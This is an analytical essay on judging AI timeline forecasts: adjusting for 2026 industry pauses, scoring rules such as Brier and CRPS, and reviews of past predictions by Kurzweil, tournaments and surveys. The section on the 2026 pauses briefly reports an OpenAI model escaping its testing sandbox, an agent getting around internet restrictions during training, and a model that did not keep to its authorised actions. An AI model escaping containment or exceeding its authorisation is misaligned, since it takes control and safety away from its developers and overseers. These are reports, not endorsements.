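A forecaster should state in advance what counts as a slowdown. She might choose a legal cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, or a total of 60 days in which the leading companies train no new top model. If such a slowdown happens, she can void the forecast, so that it counts neither for nor against her, or extend its deadline by the time lost.

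A forecaster can simply void her predictions when a slowdown occurs, but she has to void successes as well as failures. If she counts a milestone that arrives despite the slowdown and discards one that doesn't, her optimistic predictions can improve her record but can't hurt it.

Even a consistent rule can distort her record, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is moving fast. Imagine 100 cases in which she correctly puts the chance of a milestone, without a slowdown, at 50%. In the 50 cases where AI is fast enough to reach it, governments intervene 60% of the time, leaving 20 without a slowdown. In the 50 slower cases, they intervene 10% of the time, leaving 45. The milestone arrives in only 20 of the remaining 65 cases, or 31%, so her correct forecasts look far too confident. This worry is realistic because in September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave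 the speed of AI progress since the summer as one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Estimating the lost time keeps all the cases. A simple formula is:

lost time = length of the restraint × (1 − speed during it / speed without it)

If a company stops half of its progress for two weeks, it loses one week, but the field as a whole may lose less. Suppose a company with a one-month lead stops for three months while its rivals continue at the same speed. The rivals catch up after a month, and the best AI is then about one month behind where it would have been. *AI 2027* estimated that the top American companies were at most two months apart, so a pause by one company alone can't delay the frontier by much more than two months.

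### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause included two weeks without reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the lag was a matter of weeks.

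Anthropic took a similar measure, described at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when it paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Other training could continue, so Anthropic probably lost less time than the pause lasted.

OpenAI's September pause went further. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions, and that OpenAI was pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An agent without tools can do little research, so a long pause of this kind would interrupt the feedback loop at the centre of *AI 2027* as well as delaying products.

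A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Users therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out.

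The replacement was clearly better than GPT-6 Astra on tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that it scored 62 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But thezvi found that it had become less useful in many ways. Outsiders would also need the shelved model's scores to work out how much progress OpenAI lost.

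There is little sign that the shelving changed the direction of development. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. The capability most important in *AI 2027* therefore kept growing, and OpenAI released it a little later.

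Between the two Astra releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the general index, according to Mynavi News. OpenAI lost its lead on those measures, but the best available AI kept improving.

Anthropic next delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January at the earliest, though no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff for security work, in which they fixed more than 18,000 issues. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, including leaders of capabilities work. A lasting transfer on that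 scale might affect Anthropic's path more than a six-week delay would, but Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How much time a waiting period buys

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a legal limit on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

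A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose research runs at twice its normal speed with the old model and would run at 2.5 times normal speed with the new one. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of normal research instead of 150. It can make up the missing 30 in 12 days with the new model, so the delay is 12 days. If the new model would have raised the speed from five times normal to ten, the delay would be 30 days. The same rule causes longer delays as each new model's speedup over the previous one grows, and the delays from successive models add up.

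The AI Futures Model can give rough estimates of this because it has explicitly simulated the leading model's training run since August. The group made that change while working on its own policy proposals. The table combines results from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which both use the model.

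| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain medians. They also rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The two analyses agree well, but they use the same forecasting model, so any mistakes in it would affect both.

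Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts. On his median estimate, a forecaster who extended her deadline by six weeks to account for the delay would be adding roughly seventeen times too much.

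Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. By their figures, as the wait for each model is lengthened from 14 to 60 days, each extra day delays superintelligence by almost two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about six months for each model.

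In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considered Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly worth commenting on. Lifland called the experiment non-negligible and good practice for longer waits, but by his estimates it is a short delay on the expected path.

### An agreement that includes China

Lifland thinks getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He cites his group's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as an example of the kind of deal he wants. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible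 without losing to China.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks powerful AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to a pause that some of those countries don't join.

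An enforceable agreement would remove the main weakness of the 2026 pauses, which is that competitors carry on, but it would need a way to catch cheating. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the mechanism would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Verification is difficult even domestically. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi writes that they are withholding some of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

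Some limits are easier to check than others. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A forecaster could make her forecast conditional on any of these, but she would need a number for any threshold she used.

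Political support for a binding agreement is weak. After Amodei's September essay, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, but it does not limit development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill in Congress from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders that would go beyond a slowdown and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

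If a deal to slow AI did hold for years, it would make little sense to just push back the dates in an old forecast. Estimating the lost time would require working out how many chips, researchers and new methods the world would have had in, say, 2032 without the deal. Events might also come in a different order, which would be a different trajectory and need its own forecast. For example, ways to check an AI's goals might arrive before automated research instead of after it.

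### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Forecasts of AI can change how people develop it, which is known as reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues list it among the limitations of current forecasting methods. In the example at the start of this section, the overall chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 was 50%. If publishing the forecast alarms governments and raises the chance of a slowdown from 25% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 40%. If publication starts a race instead, the chance of a slowdown might drop to 10%, and extra money might raise the chance of reaching the milestone without a slowdown from 60% to 75%. The overall chance would then be almost 70%.

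Lifland and colleagues hope for the first effect. Their November post predicts automated AI research in 2027, but it also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments did as they ask, 2027 would pass without automated AI research.

The second effect is plausible too. Amodei thinks being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over safety, but he concedes that it "also accelerates the field". thezvi argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to join. A government that reads a forecast of 2027 may decide it has to get there before its rivals. Trump's remark about winning fits that pattern, but he was answering a call to slow down, and the remark doesn't show that anyone sped up. Better evidence would be larger chip orders or research budgets that officials justify by citing the short forecast.

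A forecaster who explains a miss by saying that people heeded her warning needs to show that their restraint was large enough to account for it. Suppose she predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher for December 2027, it arrives a year late, and the only restraint was a 14-day wait for each new model. By Lifland's estimate, the wait accounts for about two weeks of the delay, and the other fifty weeks are error in her forecast.

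She also needs evidence that the warning caused the restraint. Meeting minutes or laws that cite the forecast would help, especially if the people responsible had opposed a slowdown before reading it. Anthropic's delays don't yet meet this standard. Amodei was worried about progress he could observe inside the company, and he might have done the same if nobody had written *AI 2027*.

A forecaster who says deliberate restraint delayed AI has a much stronger case if AI was on schedule until the restraint began, developers outside it kept to the predicted pace, and progress recovered when it ended. Her case is weaker if indicators were falling behind before the restraint began, as it would be if she blamed an outside shock. A worldwide agreement would leave no unrestrained developers to compare with, so she would have to rely on the predictions she published before it for how far AI would have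 come by each date.

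## Scoring past predictions that came true late or early

Someone still has to score a prediction when its milestone arrives years early, or when it arrives late and no slowdown explains the gap. The scoring method matters a lot, because the usual one gives a prediction that came true a month late the same score as one that never came true.

### What a deadline does to a score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that an event would happen by the end of December 2025. If it happened in time, she scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it didn't, she scores (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64.

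A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.64 whether it happens in January 2026 or never. The score can't separate these cases because the question covered only one deadline. Yet a January arrival suggests that she had the trajectory right and was slightly wrong about the timing, while an event that never comes suggests that she had the trajectory wrong.

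A grader can get round this by asking about every date. For the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the forecaster gives the chance that the event will have happened by each point in time, and the grader adds up the squared errors at all of them:

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − H(t)]² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance that the event has happened by time t. H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. A simpler version of the score adds up the squared differences between F(t) and H(t) at the end of each year.

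Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, might both give an event an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2025. Ana thinks that if the event misses that date, it will happen soon after, while Ben thinks it will happen by then or not at all.

| | By end of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Score if it came in January 2026 | Score if it hasn't come by the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 0.65 | 3.31 |
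| Ben | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.76 | 2.56 |

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, gave the same probability that an event would happen by a 2025 deadline, and it didn't. Ana had expected any miss to be a delay, while Ben had expected a miss to mean that the event wouldn't happen at all. Ana's forecast was better if the event happened a month late, and Ben's was better if it never happens. Their Brier scores for the 2025 deadline would be identical in both cases.

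If a forecaster puts all her probability on one date, the CRPS is the number of years by which she missed. Simon and Newell's chess forecast, read as a prediction for 1967, would score 30 because it came true thirty years late. A milestone that came thirty years early would get the same score, so the rule doesn't favor caution or boldness. But it penalizes a three-year error equally on a two-year forecast and a forty-year one. A grader who cares about pace can score the logarithm of the waiting time instead, so that taking twice as long as predicted gets the same penalty whether the forecast was for two years or forty.

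### Marking forecasts that are still open

Most AI forecasts concern events that haven't happened, and statisticians call such data censored. The grader can still add up the squared errors for the dates that have passed. The imaginary forecaster introduced at the start gave her milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and 35% by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, her score is 0.04 + 0.12, or 0.16. A rival who had said 50% and 80% would score 0.25 + 0.64, or 0.89.

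Running scores favour cautious forecasters, because someone who says "never" has a perfect record until the event happens. These scores are useful for identifying forecasters whose predicted dates were too early, but those whose dates were too late can score well for decades.

Ignoring open forecasts causes the opposite error. Suppose a forecaster expects ten milestones around the end of 2030, and one arrives each year from 2026 to 2035. Five come before her date and five after it, so she has no bias. But at the end of 2027, a grader who looks only at milestones that have arrived will find two, both at least three years early, and conclude that she badly underestimated progress.

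### Hits, partials and misses

Public scorecards usually count hits and ignore probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Since 2018 they have graded 69 predictions: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% (33/69) if only hits count, or 57% (39.5/69) if each partial counts as half a hit.

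The gap between the two scoring methods is much wider for the latest batch. The 2024 predictions produced five hits, two partials and three misses, which is 50% on the strict count or 60% with half credit for partials. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses, which is a terrible 20% on the strict count or a mediocre 45% with half credit.

A prediction that comes true after its twelve months are up is a miss and earns no partial credit. A prediction earns half a point if it named the right event at the wrong size, the right trend but the wrong company, or a threshold that somebody approached without crossing. In 2023 the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which was a miss a year later and came true after that. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit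 part of the trade war between the United States and China. That was a miss in 2019, though by 2022 the export controls centred on chips.

The State of AI Report defends its strict scoring by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is fair, since many predictions eventually come true if they have no end date. But the report also attributes its misses more to timing than to direction, and neither percentage shows this. Giving half a point to each of the two predictions above that came true late would raise the score from 57% to 59%. Giving half a point to each of the 23 misses, as if all of them eventually came true, would raise it to 74%. Publishing the length of the delay next to each miss would be more useful than any of these totals.

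A hit rate is also hard to judge without probabilities. A rate of 48% would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for unlikely ones, and the authors say most of theirs were unlikely. Their predictions from 2018 to 2024 were most accurate on what companies would build and sell, at 75% with partial credit, and least accurate on geopolitics and investment, at 38%. *AI 2027* was similarly weak at predicting how the Chinese government would respond.

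### Whether it happened, and when

The alternative is to score whether a prediction came true separately from when it did. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did this for a large collection of old forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Their work grew out of a study for the American defence department. That study examined whether such forecasts could be evaluated systematically, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

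Of nine attributes that might affect accuracy, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. The events experts forecast were more likely to happen, but quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation predicted timing more accurately. Some technologies arrived earlier than predicted and others later.

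This suggests trusting experts more about AI's trajectory and trend lines more about its timeline. But forecasters probably applied the methods to different questions. They can extrapolate only what somebody already measures, such as chip speed, and the timing of a technology with a long record of measurements may be easier to predict by any method. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at several such reviews and found it hard to learn much from them. Old forecasts are often too vague to judge, rarely come with probabilities, and can seldom be compared with a simple baseline to show how difficult they were.

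Other reviews had mixed results. For Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), eight experts judged a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. They rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, though those about computers and communication did far better than the rest. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found "respectably high" accuracy in forecasts from the 1990s about 2020. The success with computers is encouraging for AI forecasters, but faster and cheaper computers continued an existing trend, which human-level AI may not do.

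### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known review of predicted dates for AI. It started from a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, and the median answer in a survey. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

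Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the suspicion that forecasters place AI just before their own deaths, so that it can save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it. Predictions did cluster 16 to 25 years after they were made, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions falling in that range. The two groups looked almost identical, and so did 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no special skill at predicting when AI would arrive.

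That comparison rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had one for whether a prediction appealed to expert authority instead of to a model or an argument, and somebody had misread it. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups, as experts in some entries and non-experts in others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

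| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who chose to work on general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. This could mean that they know more or that optimists choose that work.

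The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so a prediction could have failed by then only by being too early. Any prediction that was too late was still open. The failed predictions resemble the rest, which is a good reason to suspect that people choose dates about twenty years away because that distance feels comfortable, but it doesn't show that the later predictions are wrong.

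The database also depends on who publishes. A rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found that surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people, because few people write books predicting that little will happen soon. In a 1973 survey by Donald Michie, the most common answer was that computers would take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence. MIRI thinks those respondents did pretty well. Armstrong's method recorded each survey as a single entry, so a survey of a hundred cautious researchers could count the same as one optimistic author's prediction.

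### Grading Kurzweil

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* reports how volunteers graded 172 predictions about 2009 from a 1999 book by Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. In one group, 42% of the grades were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30% in another. Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147 on a different count.

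Some of that gap comes from how people divide a text into predictions. If one sentence forecasts both smart motorways and ordinary local roads, a grader who counts two predictions can give credit for the safe one about ordinary roads. Leniency about dates matters too. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructs graders that a prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Adding the word "around" can therefore change the grade from false to true, which rewards vagueness. If the forecast had given a probability for each year, graders could have credited a near miss without rewarding vague wording.

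His predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Slashdot, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, and their marks were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The graders unanimously marked five statements false, all about virtual reality and similar ways to make a distant person seem to be in the room.

Admirers could say that Kurzweil was right but early. His dates may have been a fixed ten years too early, or progress may have run at half the speed he expected. Under either theory, his ten-year predictions would come true in 2019, so a good score that year couldn't show which theory was right. His twenty-year predictions would come true in 2029 if he was ten years early and in 2039 if progress is half as fast. The predictions should score higher when graded again later in any case, because technologies rarely disappear once they exist. The virtual-reality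 predictions look like a separate problem, since software such as speech recognition improved much more as he predicted.

### Forecasts made since 2022

Newer tests record probabilities before the outcome is known and ask many people the same questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the table of surprises for AI looks like this, with the chances each group had given to what actually happened:

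| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were much further off. But forecasters don't always underestimate technology. Both groups expected green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did. By 2024 these machines captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

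Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favored both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

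A survey at the end of 2024 asked 421 people about AI in 2025. They were mostly fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
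| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except on Cybench, though forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Their revenue forecasts were much too low, and their forecasts of public concern were much too high.

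They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to prove a lack of skill, but the forecasters' impressive record on benchmarks didn't carry over to these questions.

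Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, at $17 billion. Part of the revenue error came from a starting point that was too low. The survey's 2024 figure of about $4.5 billion included OpenAI revenue from August, and the true total in December was probably about $6.4 billion. She had multiplied the survey's figure by almost four. Multiplying $6.4 billion by the same amount gives about $24 billion, which would have roughly halved her error.

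Her median prediction for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 60% chance of a figure between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July, without counting xAI, so her median will probably be too low again, though the actual figure may still fall within her range.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he had joined in August 2025.

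| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most people: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most people: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

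Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but his forecast was still more than three years too late. Respondents to the earlier survey were more accurate with less information. At the end of 2024, they expected 40% within a year. Eight months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts somewhat less, and *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much too soon. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they expected. For a six-month prediction, that means a delay of at most a year. If the same ratio held for a five-year prediction, the event could take 15 years, but 18 months of results is too short a record to tell whether the ratio holds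 for longer predictions.

Todd's comparison also includes forecasts whose dates haven't arrived yet. If people expected a benchmark score in 2030, then in 2026 it can have come early, but it can't yet be late. Forecasts for dates already past, such as the LEAP forecast of 4% of work tasks, don't have this problem, and they also turned out too low. So forecasters probably did underestimate progress, but the most dramatic examples make the underestimates look larger than a full set of forecasts would.

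### What good scores leave open

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores very well and still know little about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take decades. A crucial part of their disagreement is how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about how far away AGI is. Two people could agree on every score for the next five years and still disagree by thirty years about AGI. In the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later were about equally accurate in their predictions for 2025.

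In a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI system, while the experts gave 2046. The two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions, so their accuracy doesn't show which date is more likely to be right. The institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks.

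The experts did better on the AI questions, which arguably should count for more. For each of the four outcomes in the table, they gave a probability between two and four times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a rough estimate of the experts' advantage, about 65 to 1. But this treats the outcomes as independent, when better language models probably caused all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the advantage is closer to the average ratio, about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, and adding more benchmarks would raise it much less than if the outcomes were independent.

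A grader can also change a forecaster's record by choosing which predictions to include. Kurzweil counted at most 147 predictions where the volunteers counted 172. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, though it publishes its reasons and warns readers to be suspicious of its "partial" grades. Todd didn't count the numbers in his original article as formal forecasts, but he reports them and judges three or four of them too slow. The best protection is to fix the list of questions in advance and grade all of them, as the tournament did, although someone still had to choose its 172 questions.

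### New dates or a new path

When predictions came true early, forecasters mostly responded by revising their estimates of how fast AI was progressing. Todd traces his errors to two mistakes about rates. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected low scores by adding the previous year's gain instead of multiplying by the same factor. If a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year, adding another eight points gives 18% the next year, while multiplying by five again gives 50%. Multiplying works better at low scores, though it has to fail as a score approaches 100%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

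In 2025 he named four sources of improvement that he said would keep working through 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more thinking time and better software for agents. All four were still working in October 2026, so he had little reason to replace his account of what drives progress.

Todd's forecast about mathematics was different because it concerned the path of AI progress. He had suspected that solving hard problems with known answers would be much easier for AI than having new ideas. If the proofs from 2026 hold up, moving the date earlier won't correct that forecast. He would need to give up the supposed gap, or at least find out whether it still exists in fields where answers are harder to check.

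Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also followed the existing trend. She expected the Epoch index to rise from 154 to 169, almost exactly its recent yearly gain, and put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by December at only 10%. Revenue had surprised her most, and she responded by checking the question and the baseline before changing anything else.

As with *AI 2027*, no single change of speed would correct the survey's forecasts for every indicator. In 2025 revenue far exceeded the forecast, while public concern about technology rose less than a sixth as much as people expected. Even for revenue, a bolder forecast can be too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion a year, which he thinks may be an overestimate.

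## Excuses for failed forecasts and commitments made in advance

Forecasters usually explain their misses, and some of their explanations are correct. A company may really have been a few months late, or a government may have intervened. But a forecaster who chooses her explanation after seeing the result can nearly always find one that lets her keep her view of the world.

### How political experts explained their misses

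The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this habit in experts on world politics. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes how he asked each expert what would happen in a country if certain conditions held, and how confident she was in the understanding of politics behind that forecast. Once the outcome was clear, he asked her again about the forecast and her confidence.

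Experts whose forecasts had failed stayed almost as confident in their understanding of politics as those whose forecasts had come true. They protected it with arguments that Tetlock calls belief-system defences. An AI forecaster could use any of them:

| Defence | What an AI forecaster might say |
| --- | --- |
| Off on timing | It will still happen, a few years later |
| Near miss | The model fell one point short of the threshold |
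| Outside shock | A war cut off the supply of chips |
| Unmet condition | I assumed that nobody would slow development down |
| Right mistake | It was safer to warn too early than too late |
| Bad luck | I gave it 80%, and the other 20% happened |
| Unpredictable world | Nobody can forecast this kind of thing |

The Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), a summary of a Tetlock talk, reports that experts on the Iraq war were then saying "It almost went my way" and "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances". Tetlock had seen similar excuses in the 1980s, when political advisers on the left and the right explained away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people keep their opinions whatever happens.

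Experts were less willing to accept near-miss arguments that counted against them. Those who had been right seldom conceded that they had almost been wrong, though luck must have helped some of them too.

An expert can reasonably change her general views only a little after a failed forecast if the forecast was a weak test of them. To account for this, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view was correct and how likely it was if a rival view was. Bayes' rule then determined how much they should change their minds. Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than the rule required.

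### When a defence is true

In October 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Anyone who had predicted a vote for independence could truthfully say that it almost happened. Such a close result suggests that the vote could have gone either way, so this is a good defence for a forecaster who had given independence a 50% chance, but a much weaker one for a forecaster who had given it 95%.

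It is often hard to tell whether a defence is true, so it helps to look at what else would follow if it were. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists routinely protect a central theory by changing a secondary assumption, and that they are often right to do so. For example, in the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

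Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another unknown planet, Vulcan, was the cause. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

Le Verrier made the same kind of excuse both times, and nobody could have told from the excuse alone which was sound. By Lakatos's criterion, a revision counts in a theory's favour if it predicts something new that observers then find, and against it if it only accommodates the failure. A new prediction that nobody has tested yet counts neither for nor against the theory.

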